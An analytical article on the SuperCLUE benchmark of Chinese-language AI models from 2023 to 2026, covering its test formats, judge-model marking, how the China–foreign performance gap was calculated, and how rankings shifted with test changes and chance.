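# SuperCLUE's reports on Chinese and international language models, 2023 to 2025

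## What SuperCLUE is and how its tests produce a score

SuperCLUE is a Chinese project that tests large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on tasks written in Chinese. It ranks Chinese models and scores leading foreign ones alongside them. The project launched on 9 May 2023. Its team had earlier built CLUE (Chinese Language Understanding Evaluation), a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for the smaller language models of 2020. SuperCLUE's best-known result is that the gap between the best foreign model and the best Chinese model shrank from 30.12% in May 2023 to 1.29% in August 2024.

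*SuperCLUE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the academic paper on the test, has ten authors, seven from CLUE and three from Westlake University in Hangzhou. By October 2024 the team was describing itself as an independent third-party evaluator of artificial general intelligence, according to *Chinese open source models lead foreign ones*, an issue of ChinAI, the newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI. The original aim was narrower. In an announcement two days after the launch, CLUE (2023) said it wanted to know how well Chinese models handle different kinds of task, and how they compare with leading foreign models and with people. The team promised monthly updates and invited developers to apply for testing, having already received more than twenty applications.

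The reports came out less often than monthly. Table.Media's *Chinese AI companies quickly become better at language processing* (2024) cites results for February 2024, and editions followed for April, the first half of the year, October and December. Reports are published after the period they are named for: the October report came out on 8 November, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured*, and the December table is dated 8 January 2025. Alongside the general test, CLUE maintains specialised ones for safety, finance, cars, long documents, images and video, among others. The gap figures come from the general test, which the team has rebuilt several times.

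### May 2023: multiple choice

The first version used only closed-ended questions, each with four options and one right answer, divided into three groups. Basic abilities covered ten areas, including dialogue, reasoning, calculation and code. Professional abilities covered more than fifty school, university and vocational subjects. The third group covered ten topics specific to Chinese, including idioms, classical poetry, couplets, dialects and the shapes of characters.

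One sample question from the basic group tests whether a model understands a polite expression. A man praises another for how he handles problems, and the other replies "哪里哪里", literally "where, where". The model must decide whether the reply means that the speech was slurred, asks for specific strengths, expresses modesty or issues a challenge. The correct answer is modesty, which a model that translates word by word will tend to miss.

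Marking was automatic. Every model received the same form of prompt and had to pick A, B, C or D. If a model answered with text, a program tried to extract the letter, and the answer counted as wrong if the program found none. A model could therefore score low because it didn't know the answers or because it didn't follow the format. Because this was the first fully automatic round, several people also checked all the answers by hand, and CLUE found their results basically consistent with the program's.

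For the human baseline, three people independently answered the basic and Chinese-language questions, and their majority answers scored 98% and 95% respectively. A typical individual would probably score somewhat lower, because majority voting removes any one person's slips. The team acknowledged that these two groups had few questions and that multiple choice might be a poor way to test subjective or open tasks.

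### July 2023: user votes and a judge model

The paper addressed that second weakness with a test meant to predict which models people prefer in use. The work began by collecting preferences on a website named the LangYa Leaderboard, where users put questions to two anonymous models and chose the better reply. The site gathered 9,900 votes from 15 May 2023 onward. A model's score was the share of its contests it won or tied. Scores run high because a tie counts as much as a win, and all seven models with published user scores reached 69% or more.

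The team then sorted users' queries into ten categories and wrote open-ended questions, which a model answers in free text. Each category had 30 single questions and 30 follow-ups, for a total of 600. To mark the answers, the team used a judge model, which is a language model that marks other models' answers. The judge was GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. For each question, it compared the tested model's answer with ChatGPT's and chose a winner or a tie. The score was again the share of wins and ties.

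Finally, the 300 single questions were turned into closed-ended ones. GPT-3.5 wrote four options for each, and human reviewers corrected them in three rounds. This allowed a direct comparison of the two formats, which gave quite different results. Six of the eight Chinese models scored between 55% and 58% on the closed-ended questions, but between 29% and 60% on the single open-ended ones. Across all eight, the correlation between the two scores was 0.55, too weak to be statistically significant with so few models.

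The reliability of the open-ended scores depends on the judge, GPT-4. Xu and colleagues had people mark a subset of the answers in the same way and report an 80% correlation between GPT-4's and the human markers' average win rates. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 and people would rank the models similarly. It is weaker evidence that they agree on single answers, because averages can correlate highly even when the markers often disagree on particular questions.

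GPT-4 was also one of the models tested, so it judged its own answers. It led MiniMax, the best Chinese model, by 10 points on the closed-ended questions, which need no judge, and by 37 points on the open-ended ones. Some of that increase is to be expected, because the open-ended format also widened the gaps among the Chinese models. But the test design provides no way to tell how much of GPT-4's lead on those questions came from better answers and how much from a bias toward its own style.

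The paper also compares the test scores with the user votes:

| Part of the test | Correlation with user votes |
|---|---|
| Closed-ended questions | 0.80 |
| Open-ended, single questions | 0.87 |
| Open-ended, follow-up questions | 0.90 |
| 49% closed-ended, 51% follow-up | 0.94 |

The SuperCLUE paper concludes that the two formats work best together, but its correlations are more fragile than they look. The published scores exactly reproduce the correlations for the closed-ended and follow-up questions if one uses only five Chinese models. Adding the other two models with user votes, Claude-instant-v1 and RWKV-world-7B, lowers the correlation for follow-up questions from 0.90 to about 0.69. RWKV accounts for most of the drop. It won or tied 80% of its contests when users judged, but only 12% of its comparisons with ChatGPT when GPT-4 judged. The difference in opponents may explain part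 of this gap. The paper uses a 49/51 weighting because it fitted best, but a good fit is easy to find with five data points.

None of this explained how the public leaderboard calculated its totals. In November 2023, a user on CLUE's GitHub page asked how to derive the leaderboard from the paper's table, and in January 2024 another asked for sample code to run the test.

### April 2024: four judges

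By the following spring, the test had grown to 2,194 questions and 32 models, as ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* describes. The questions covered calculation, logic, code, software tool use, general knowledge, long texts, role-play, writing and safety. There were about 70,000 answers, too many for people to mark them all, so four judge models, including GPT-4 Turbo, gave each answer a mark from 1 to 5. The test no longer depended on ChatGPT as a fixed opponent, and any one judge's preferences had less effect on the scores, although GPT-4 Turbo was again both a judge and the top-ranked model.

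To check the marking, the team reviewed the judges' marks on 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. The four judges agreed with the human reviewers 93.80% of the time on average. The team also compared its scores with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between anonymous models, and found very high correlations.

The first check is more direct, but its sample was only 100 questions. If agreement is a simple yes or no for each question, that leaves an uncertainty of about five points either way. The result also depends heavily on whether a judge's 4 against a person's 5 counted as agreement. The kind of error in the remaining 6% matters more. Random errors largely cancel out over 2,194 questions, but a consistent bias towards, say, longer answers or a particular company's style would not. Such a bias could affect the ranking, because GPT-4 Turbo led the Chinese models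 from Baidu and Baichuan by only a little over 4 points.

### Late 2024: the Hard, science and arts parts

The late 2024 reports divide the test into three parts. The science part contains the technical tasks, and the arts part contains the language and knowledge tasks. The Hard part tests high-level reasoning and how precisely models follow instructions.

One Hard question, translated by ChinAI, asks how many people a company can invite to a conference on a budget of 1,000,000 yuan. Food costs *c* per person, the venue has an area of *A* square metres and holds at most *P* people, and the rent per square metre rises with attendance *p* as *r* = *kp*. The model must use the Lagrange multiplier method, a technique for finding a maximum under constraints, although simple substitution would be enough. Total cost is (*kA* + *c*)*p*, so the answer is 1,000,000 / (*kA* + *c*) or *P*, whichever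 is smaller. Requiring the Lagrange method therefore mostly tests whether the model follows instructions.

The formula for the total is simple, and anyone can check it against the December 2024 table, which the blogger 孽小倩 copied out in full in *大模型排名的量化分析,OpenAI到底领先多少* ("A quantitative analysis of model rankings: how far ahead is OpenAI?"). The total is the plain average of the three parts:

total = (Hard + science + arts) / 3

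For OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, this gives (76.7 + 87.3 + 77.1) / 3 = 80.4, the published figure. The other totals among the 42 models fit too, to within 0.1 for rounding. A few rows show the pattern:

| Model (developer) | Hard | Science | Arts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 76.7 | 87.3 | 77.1 | 80.4 |
| ChatGPT-4o-latest (OpenAI) | 57.8 | 72.1 | 80.7 | 70.2 |
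| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, China) | 54.8 | 72.0 | 78.2 | 68.3 |
| SenseChat 5.5 (SenseTime, China) | 51.5 | 71.6 | 81.8 | 68.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 (Mistral AI, France) | 11.4 | 31.2 | 56.9 | 33.2 |

The parts have equal weight, but the arts part does little to separate one model from another because its scores span only 25 points in the full table, compared with 65 for the Hard part and 56 for science. The Hard part adds 7.3 points to o1's 12-point lead over DeepSeek-V3 and the science part adds 5.1, while the arts part subtracts 0.4. SenseChat has the highest arts score, nearly 5 points above o1's, but its total is 12 points below o1's. The total therefore mainly reflects reasoning and technical skill. Fluency in Chinese is also required, but most of the stronger models already have it.

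The scale has no natural pass mark either. The Jamestown Foundation, referring to the 2023 paper, writes that scores above 60 exceed a standard level of performance because most models score between 55 and 60. The paper sets no such threshold, and its range of 55% to 60% is the accuracy of most Chinese models on a different test, the closed-ended questions of July 2023.

### 2025 and after: six tasks, then weights

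In 2025 SuperCLUE replaced the three parts with a list of tasks. According to a machine-written summary on a blog page titled *testing*, the report for the first half of the year covered 45 models and six tasks: mathematical reasoning, scientific reasoning, code generation, agent work (planning and carrying out a job in several steps), precise instruction following, and hallucination control (avoiding invented facts). The summary does not describe how SuperCLUE marked the answers.

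Idioms, poetry and other topics specific to Chinese made up one of the three groups of abilities in May 2023, but two years later they had no task of their own. SuperCLUE still tested models in Chinese, but most of what it measured by then could be tested equally well in any language.

SuperCLUE later replaced the plain average with a weighted one. *中文大模型谁最强？* (2026) ("Which Chinese model is strongest?"), by the technology news site Kuai Keji (快科技), gives the weights for the July 2026 edition. Agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming job over many steps, counts for 25% of the total and mathematics for 18%. Science, instruction following and hallucination control count for 16% each, and task planning for 9%. By November the test had changed again, to five tasks and 19 models, according to 快科技's *最强中文大模型出炉* (2026).

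The newer tasks are long and seem to contain few problems. In an update of 18 November, covered in 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026), two new Chinese models each scored 57.69% on agentic coding, 15.38 points more than their predecessors. The predecessors had run out of time on 69.23% and 26.92% of the problems. All four figures are multiples of 1/26, so the task probably contains 26 problems, or a small multiple of that. If there are 26, each extra problem solved adds almost 4 points to a model's coding score.

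## How the gap was calculated and what the reports found

### The formula

The gap in each report depends on the scores of the best Chinese model and the reference model, which is the foreign model with the highest total.

gap = (reference model's score − best Chinese model's score) / reference model's score × 100%

This formula is inferred from the May 2023 figures. CLUE put SparkDesk, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, 23 points behind GPT-4, and SuperCLUE later published the gap for that month as 30.12%, so the percentage is not the difference in points. If it is a share of GPT-4's score, GPT-4 scored about 76.4 (23 / 0.3012) and SparkDesk about 53.4. Because 23 is rounded, GPT-4's score could be anywhere from 74.7 to 78.0.

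If the gap were instead a share of SparkDesk's score, SparkDesk would have scored 76.4 and GPT-4 99.4. Neither score fits CLUE's other results, in which people beat GPT-4 by 30 points on calculation, and Chinese models typically scored 60–70% on basic abilities and 30–60% on professional and Chinese-specific ones.

Dividing by the reference model's score makes the same difference in points a larger percentage when scores are low. A difference of about 12 points was a gap of 15.0% in December 2024 and 16.5% in November 2026, because the top score had fallen.

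The formula also does not adjust for guessing. On the four-option questions of May 2023, a model that guessed at random would score about 25%. If only the marks above that level are counted, SparkDesk was about 45% behind GPT-4. Random guessing does not earn marks this way on open-ended questions, which is one reason to be careful when comparing the 30.12% gap with later figures.

### The gap from 2023 to 2026

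The table covers six of SuperCLUE's reports. In it, ≈ marks an estimate and ≥ marks a lower limit, both derived from other published figures. The last two gaps come from applying the formula to published totals.

| Edition | Reference model | Best Chinese model | Difference in points | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4, ≈76.4 | SparkDesk, ≈53.4 | 23 | 30.12% |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | ERNIE Bot 4.0 or Baichuan3 | over 4 | ≥5% |
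| August 2024 | – | – | ≈1 | 1.29% |
| October 2024 | o1-preview, ≥75.0 | ≥68.9 | ≥6.1 | 8.19% |
| December 2024 | o1, 80.4 | DeepSeek-V3 and SenseChat 5.5, 68.3 | 12.1 | 15.0% |
| November 2026 | Gemini-4-Argon, 73.62 | Kimi-K3.1-Pro, 61.46 | 12.2 | 16.5% |

SuperCLUE published several editions in the nearly two years between the last two rows, so the table does not show whether the gap stayed near 15% throughout.

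CLUE wrote in May 2023 that Chinese models were gradually closing in on OpenAI's. The test was then two days old and had produced one round of results, so this was largely a forecast. Later figures supported it, at least until the autumn of 2024. In April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo led Baidu's ERNIE Bot 4.0 and Baichuan3 by more than 4 points, which is a gap of at least 5% if GPT-4 Turbo scored 80 or less.

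The August gap of 1.29% amounts to about one point if the reference model scored between 70 and 80. SuperCLUE gives models within about one point of each other the same rank, so by that rule the best Chinese and foreign models were roughly level.

According to ChinAI, the release of OpenAI's o1 soon widened the gap again, to 8%. The Jamestown Foundation gives the figure as 8.19% but dates it to August 2024. That date must be wrong, because OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public version of o1, on 12 September. The figure is from the October report.

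TechWeb's *最新中文大模型排名出炉！Kimi拿下国内第一，Gemini登顶总榜* (2026) ("Latest Chinese model ranking: Kimi first in China, Gemini first overall") gives the totals for November 2026. Google's Gemini-4-Argon led with 73.62, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, was the best Chinese model with 61.46.

Two weeks later, 快科技 reported new results for Alibaba and Tencent. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored 61.61, up 18.39 points from its predecessor, and Tencent's Hy4 scored 61.01, up 18.05. Measured against Gemini's earlier score, these results reduce the gap only from 16.5% to 16.3%, because the formula uses only the highest-scoring Chinese model and Kimi had already scored almost as high. The gap therefore doesn't reflect how many strong models a country has.

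### How much depends on the reference model

The choice of foreign model affects the gap even more. The December 2024 table in *大模型排名的量化分析,OpenAI到底领先多少* gives DeepSeek-V3 a total of 68.3, which can be compared with the total of any foreign model in the test. The middle columns below show how many points each foreign model was ahead of DeepSeek-V3, with a minus sign where DeepSeek-V3 was ahead.

| Foreign model | Total | Hard | Science | Arts | Gap |
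|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 80.4 | 21.9 | 15.3 | −1.1 | 15.0% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 74.2 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 0.3 | 8.0% |
| ChatGPT-4o-latest (OpenAI) | 70.2 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.7% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Exp (Google) | 68.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −1.6 | −0.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 67.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.9% |

The gap between the best Chinese model and o1, the best model anyone had released, is 15.0%. The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and ChatGPT-4o-latest is 2.7%. Neither of these two models reasons at length before it answers, so the smaller gap is the better guide to how well Chinese developers could build that kind of model. They could do so almost as well as OpenAI. On science questions, the two models were practically equal.

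The published gap nearly doubled between October and December, from 8.19% to 15.0%, mostly because OpenAI had replaced o1-preview with the full o1. The table shows that o1-preview took both tests, and that the best Chinese model was 8.19% behind it in October and 8.0% behind it in December.

Calling the December figure a gap between China and the rest of the world, or even between China and the United States, would also be misleading, because only OpenAI had models above 70 points. Google's best model in the table was level with DeepSeek-V3 and Anthropic's was slightly behind. Nine Chinese models, from eight companies, scored higher than Grok-2, the entry from Elon Musk's company xAI.

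SuperCLUE tested o1 through OpenAI's website, but it tested nearly all the other leading models, including o1-preview and DeepSeek-V3, through an API, which lets software connect to a model directly. A website can add its own instructions or tools to a model, so o1's score is not quite comparable with theirs. It is hard to know how much this affected o1's result, if at all.

Chinese developers had begun to build reasoning models by then, but these scored poorly on this test. DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview scored 63.8, below the same company's ordinary DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored 54.3. They scored only 44.9 and 26.6 on the Hard part, possibly because it also tests whether a model follows instructions precisely, which long reasoning does not guarantee. DeepSeek released its full reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, twelve days after the date on the table. The 15% figure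 therefore reflects a short period when OpenAI had a finished reasoning model and its Chinese competitors had mostly early versions.

### Hard tasks

Reasoning had been a weak point for Chinese models from the start. In May 2023, GPT-4's largest leads over the other models were in logical reasoning and text generation, at 20 points or more. Most other models scored between 30 and 50 on logic and calculation, according to CLUE.

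By October 2024 the reports had a separate score for hard tasks. On this Hard part, o1-preview scored 64.89 and the top Chinese model, GLM-4-Plus from the start-up Zhipu AI, scored 51.09. The formula gives a gap of 21%, more than twice the gap in the total score. ChinAI calls the difference "quite substantial".

Two months later, the Hard gap was much smaller against o1-preview but much larger against o1. DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.8, 14% behind o1-preview and 29% behind o1. The gap to o1-preview seems to have narrowed because DeepSeek's new model was better, not because the questions happened to suit Chinese models. GLM-4-Plus also took the December test and was 15.1 points behind o1-preview, slightly more than its 13.8 points in October. Chinese developers therefore closed about a third of the gap to o1-preview on Hard tasks in two months, while OpenAI moved further ahead with o1.

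On the arts part, however, 16 of the 29 Chinese models scored higher than o1. ChatGPT-4o-latest and o1-preview also beat o1 there, so the result reflects a weakness in o1 more than Chinese superiority in language. The best Chinese model, SenseTime's SenseChat 5.5, scored 81.8 and the best international model, ChatGPT-4o-latest, scored 80.7, which is in practice a tie.

### How much depends on the type of question

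The figures for late 2024 come from tests with the same three parts. The comparison with May 2023 is less reliable because SuperCLUE switched from closed-ended to open-ended questions in between, and the type of question can change the gap a great deal.

The scores of GPT-4 and MiniMax in the July 2023 paper by Xu and colleagues show by how much:

| Type of question | GPT-4 | MiniMax | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
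| Closed-ended | 70.67 | 60.67 | 14% |
| Open-ended | 94.64 | 57.94 | 39% |

The same team tested the same models, but one gap is almost three times the other. The difference, 25 percentage points, is nearly as large as the published decline from 30.12% to 1.29%. The closed-ended gap is only half the 30.12% from May. The May test also used multiple choice, but it had different questions and a different Chinese model.

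The July test counted wins and ties against ChatGPT, while the April 2024 test gave each answer a mark. Unlike marks, win rates magnify small differences in quality. If one model is slightly better than ChatGPT on every question and another is slightly worse, the first wins every comparison and the second wins none, so the gap is 100%. Judges who mark from 1 to 5 might give the same two models averages of 4.0 and 3.8, a gap of 5%. Because the scoring methods differed, it does not follow that open-ended questions always widen the gap, and that real progress by 2024 was therefore even greater than the published figures suggest.

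The gap fell from 30% in May 2023 to around 5% in April 2024, but the test also changed between those dates. Without results from the same models on both versions, the two figures can't be put on one scale, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from better Chinese models and how much from the new test.

The models' rankings are better evidence of progress than the percentage gaps because they depend less on how a test is scored. In May 2023, SparkDesk trailed GPT-4 and was also 13 points behind GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's older and weaker model. By December 2024, the best Chinese models were level with or ahead of the leading entries from Google and Anthropic. A change in scoring could shrink a 30% gap to 5%, but it is much less likely to move a whole group of models past strong competitors. The Chinese models therefore did gain ground, though exactly how much is unknown.

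### Open-weight models

China's strongest results were in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In May 2023 the foreign open-weight model in the test was Vicuna-13B, which American researchers had built on Meta's LLaMA. It ranked near the bottom, 20 points behind SparkDesk. BELLE-13B, another LLaMA-based model that CLUE tested, had additional training on Chinese and scored more than 10 points higher than Vicuna. Much of Vicuna's weakness therefore probably came from a lack of Chinese training data.

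Foreign open-weight models then improved. ChinAI reports that Meta's Llama 3 led the open-weight models in April 2024, although Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models did well at several sizes. Six months later, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V2.5 were both ahead of the best Llama models on Chinese prompts. Among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B also ranked above Google's Gemma-2-9B.

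The October report also claimed that Chinese open-weight models were close to the best closed ones, citing Qwen2.5-72B's score of 68.90, only 2.34 points below the average of the world's top five closed models. Qwen2.5-72B was further behind the best model, o1-preview. The 8.19% gap implies that o1-preview scored at least 75.0, at least 6 points more than Qwen2.5-72B. In the December table, the top five closed models averaged 72.3. Qwen2.5-72B was 6.9 points below that average, and DeepSeek-V3, which is also open-weight, was 4.0 points below. The best open-weight model was therefore further behind the top-five average than in October, mostly because of o1.

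In December, Chinese open-weight models had a large lead over foreign ones. DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.3, while Llama-3.3-70B, the best foreign open-weight model in the table, scored 59.4. The formula gives a gap of −15% between them, so by this measure DeepSeek-V3 was as far ahead of Llama as it was behind o1. The table leaves out Meta's largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, so the true lead may have been smaller.

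Part of the lead reflects testing in Chinese, which is not among the eight languages that Meta lists as supported by Llama 3.3. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size, scored 7.4 points higher than Llama 3.3 on the arts part and 10.9 points higher on the Hard part, but 0.2 points lower on science. These results are good evidence that someone who needed an open-weight model for work in Chinese should have chosen a Chinese one, but much weaker evidence about which developer had the better model in general.

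By November 2026, the best Chinese model in the test was open-weight. TechWeb describes Kimi-K3.1-Pro as open source and Gemini-4-Argon as closed, so the 16.5% gap between them that month was also the gap between the best closed model and one that anyone could download.

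## How far rankings and scores held from one report to the next

At least ten companies led or shared the lead among Chinese models between May 2023 and November 2026, and some early leaders later fell far down the table. A model's rank can change because a competitor has released a better model, because SuperCLUE has changed the test, or by chance. Only the first reflects progress, so it matters how much of the change is due to the other two.

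### The succession of Chinese leaders

| Edition | Leading Chinese model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | SparkDesk (iFlytek) | ≈53.4 |
| July 2023 paper | MiniMax | 57.9, open-ended questions |
| September 2023 | SenseChat V3 (SenseTime) | – |
| April 2024 | ERNIE Bot 4.0 (Baidu) or Baichuan3 (Baichuan) | – |
| May 2024, separate result | SenseChat V5 (SenseTime) | 80.03 |
| Mid-2024 | Qwen2-72B-Instruct (Alibaba) | – |
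| October 2024, Hard part only | GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu AI) | 51.09 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, SenseChat 5.5, 360zhinao2-o1 (360) | 68.3, 68.3, 67.4 |
| May 2025 | SenseNova-V6 Reasoner (SenseTime), Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro (ByteDance) | 62.96 each |
| July 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba), Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | 71.48, 70.68 |
| 5 November 2026 | Kimi-K3.1-Pro (Moonshot AI) | 61.46 |
| 18 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max (Alibaba), Kimi-K3.1-Pro, Hy4 (Tencent) | 61.61, 61.46, 61.01 |

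The September 2023 entry comes from *Is the Hottest Model in China Any Good?* (2024) in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Jiang's *Alibaba’s AI model outperforms Chinese rivals, ranks just behind OpenAI, Anthropic* lists Qwen2-72B-Instruct third overall in mid-2024, behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so the ranking is probably from the report on the first half of that year. The May 2025 result comes from SenseTime (2025), which was reporting its own success. The table has gaps, especially between May 2025 and July 2026, and there were probably other leaders in those months.

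The same companies kept returning to the top of SuperCLUE's rankings, but their order at any one time was a poor guide to their order a year later. In April 2024, ChinAI looked at the three best Chinese models in each round of the previous year and listed seven developers in an emerging first tier: Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Baichuan, Moonshot and MiniMax. Eight months later, DeepSeek, SenseTime and 360 shared first place, though none of them was on the list. All three joint leaders in November 2026 were on it.

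Baidu's ERNIE fell furthest among the better-known models. It was one of the two best Chinese models in April 2024, but that December ERNIE-4.0-Turbo scored 62.2, 6.1 points behind the leaders and below 16 other Chinese models. Kimi scored only 59.4 in December 2024, when SuperCLUE tested it through Kimi's website, but its successors were within a point of first place in July 2026 and alone in first place that November.

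DeepSeek still ranked high after 2024 but no longer led. In July 2026 DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 65.6, almost 6 points behind Qwen3.8-Max, and in early November its successor came second among Chinese models with 58.95. Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus won a bronze medal in December 2024 with a total of 65.1, and GLM-5.3 was third in China in early November 2026. Alibaba's Qwen was the most consistent of the five, although it too had one very bad result, in the first of the two November rounds.

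### New models: the case of SenseChat V5

A single release could quickly change which model led, as happened with SenseChat V5. According to ChinAI's account of the April 2024 report, GPT-4 Turbo was more than 4 points ahead of the best Chinese models. In May, SuperCLUE gave SenseChat V5 a score of 80.03, against 79.13 for GPT-4-Turbo-0125, the January version of GPT-4 Turbo.

SenseTime released SenseNova 5.0 on 23 April 2024, according to its announcement, *率先完成“云、端、边”全栈布局!大模型性能对标GPT-4 Turbo,商汤“日日新SenseNova 5.0”全面升级* (2024). When ChinaTalk asked why SenseChat was missing from SuperCLUE's April leaderboard, the company replied that submissions had closed by then. The April report therefore showed GPT-4 Turbo well ahead of every Chinese model, but SenseTime's model scored slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo a few weeks later.

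Both tests had 2,194 questions and were probably the same. If GPT-4 Turbo's score was also the same in both, ERNIE Bot 4.0 and Baichuan3 had at most about 75 points, so SenseChat V5 was roughly 5 points better than either, a large step for one release. By the formula for the gap, SenseChat V5 was 1.1% ahead of this version of GPT-4 Turbo. Three months later, SuperCLUE published a gap of 1.29% in favour of the best foreign model.

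SenseChat V5 led GPT-4 Turbo by only 0.9 points in the total and was still far behind it on code, so the result was narrower than the headline "surpasses GPT-4 Turbo" suggests. OpenAI had released a newer GPT-4 Turbo in April and GPT-4o in May. In the later ranking that Jiang describes, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the top two models, and the leading Chinese model was Alibaba's.

### A changed test: the same models in October and December 2024

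Developers can update a model that they run on their own servers without changing its name. They can't alter a copy that someone else has already downloaded, so open-weight models are the best check on whether the test itself has changed. Five of them took part in both the October and the December 2024 tests:

| Model (developer) | October | December | Change in points | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
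| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 68.90 | 65.4 | −3.5 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 60.61 | 55.5 | −5.1 | 8% |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu AI) | 56.83 | 52.4 | −4.4 | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9b (Google) | 55.48 | 48.6 | −6.9 | 12% |
| MiniCPM3-4B (ModelBest) | 53.16 | 44.2 | −9.0 | 17% |

According to the December table in *大模型排名的量化分析,OpenAI到底领先多少*, SuperCLUE ran GLM-4-9B, Gemma-2-9b and MiniCPM3-4B from downloaded copies and used the two Qwen models through an API. All five scores fell, by amounts that chance alone is very unlikely to produce. The December test was harder, because either its questions were harder or its marking was stricter. The Qwen scores are slightly weaker evidence of this, because whoever runs an API can change its settings.

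The five models stayed in the same order, but the distances between them grew. MiniCPM3-4B was 22.8% behind Qwen2.5-72B in October and 32.4% behind in December, calculated with the same formula as SuperCLUE's gap. Neither model had changed, so the whole increase of almost 10 percentage points came from the test.

The same gap in points is a larger percentage of a lower score, but that accounts for only about 1 percentage point of the increase. The rest arose because the weaker model lost more points than the stronger one.

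A simplified example shows why this happens. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions, which two models always answer correctly, and 20 hard ones, of which the stronger model gets half and the weaker a tenth. The models score 90 and 82, so the weaker model's score is 9% lower. If 20 of the easy questions are replaced with hard ones, the scores become 80 and 64, and the gap grows to 20%, because only the hard questions separate the two models. The effect has a limit, since a test so hard that both models failed every question would show no gap.

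The effect seems to have been smaller near the top of the table. On the Hard part, the gap between o1-preview and GLM-4-Plus grew only from 21% to 24%. Both are closed models, so this comparison is less reliable than the one above, but it suggests that Chinese developers made more progress in those two months than the headline figures show. The best Chinese model was about 8% behind o1-preview in both reports, but the second test was harder, so staying that close probably required a better model.

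Comparing totals from different reports can even put models in the wrong order. DeepSeek-V3 finished 2.9 points ahead of Qwen2.5-72B in the December test, which both models took, but its total of 68.3 was lower than the 68.90 Qwen2.5-72B had scored in October. Comparing those two totals would wrongly suggest that the best Chinese models had not improved. Similarly, the joint leaders' score of 62.96 in May 2025 does not show that these newer models, built to reason at length, were worse than DeepSeek-V3, because the set of tasks was different.

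### How the choice of tasks affects the order

The five open-weight models kept their order through the change from October to December, but a larger change in the tasks can reorder a table. In December, SenseChat 5.5 and DeepSeek-V3 tied for first among the Chinese models only because SuperCLUE gave equal weight to science, arts and the Hard part. Without the Hard part, the average of science and arts would have put SenseChat 5.5 first with 76.7 and DeepSeek-V3 fourth with 75.1, behind models from 360 and ZTE. On the Hard part alone, DeepSeek-V3 led the Chinese models by 3.3 points.

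iFlytek's decline also owes a good deal to the Hard part. The company's Spark V4.0 scored 52.7 in December 2024, below Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B, a long way down from SparkDesk's first place in May 2023. Its science score of 62.3 was higher than those of ERNIE-4.0-Turbo and Baichuan4, and its arts score of 75.4 was only a few points lower than theirs. But it scored 20.3 on the Hard part, less than half of what either of them did. A test without that part would have shown a company that had slipped behind the leaders, not one that had dropped out of contention.

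### Chance and the tie rule

Scores would vary from one report to the next even if the models and the kind of test stayed the same, because SuperCLUE can ask only a sample of the possible questions. The standard error measures this variation as the typical distance between a model's score on one sample and its score on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

For the 2,194 questions of spring 2024, an upper limit is easy to work out. A score of 80 varies most if the model gets full marks on 80% of the questions and nothing on the rest. The standard deviation of its marks is then √(80 × 20) = 40 points, so

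standard error = 40 / √2,194 ≈ 0.85 points

The true figure was probably lower, because the judge models gave marks from 1 to 5 and many answers would have earned a mark between those two. This estimate assumes that the questions are independent of one another and leaves out any consistent bias in the judges.

If two models had each answered a different set of 2,194 questions, the standard error of the difference between them would be up to 0.85 × √2 ≈ 1.2 points. Comparisons within a report are steadier than that, because all the models answer the same questions. A set that happens to be hard lowers everyone's score, and this shared bad luck cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If ρ is the correlation between two models' marks from question to question, and their marks vary equally, then

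standard error of the difference ≈ 1.2 × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 this gives 0.85 points, and with 0.8 it gives 0.54.

SenseChat V5's 0.9-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo was therefore between one and two standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about three tests out of ten with the lower correlation, and in about one out of ten with the higher. These figures assume the largest possible spread of marks, so the lead may be somewhat stronger evidence of a real difference than they imply. Even so, it is safer to treat the two models as level.

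SuperCLUE's own tie rule supports the same conclusion. Models less than one point apart count as tied, according to 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第1 中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026). This is a reasonable rule of thumb for a test with about 2,000 questions, though it treats small leads as real slightly too readily.

However, the rule can't apply to every pair of models. In December 2024, ERNIE-4.0-Turbo scored 62.2 and Baichuan4 scored 61.8, yet they were ranked fourth and fifth. SuperCLUE seems to start each group with its highest-scoring model and include every model within a point of it. ERNIE's group started at 63.0, so Baichuan4, 1.2 points lower, fell outside it. Without some cut of this kind, a long chain of models, each within a point of the next, would all share one rank.

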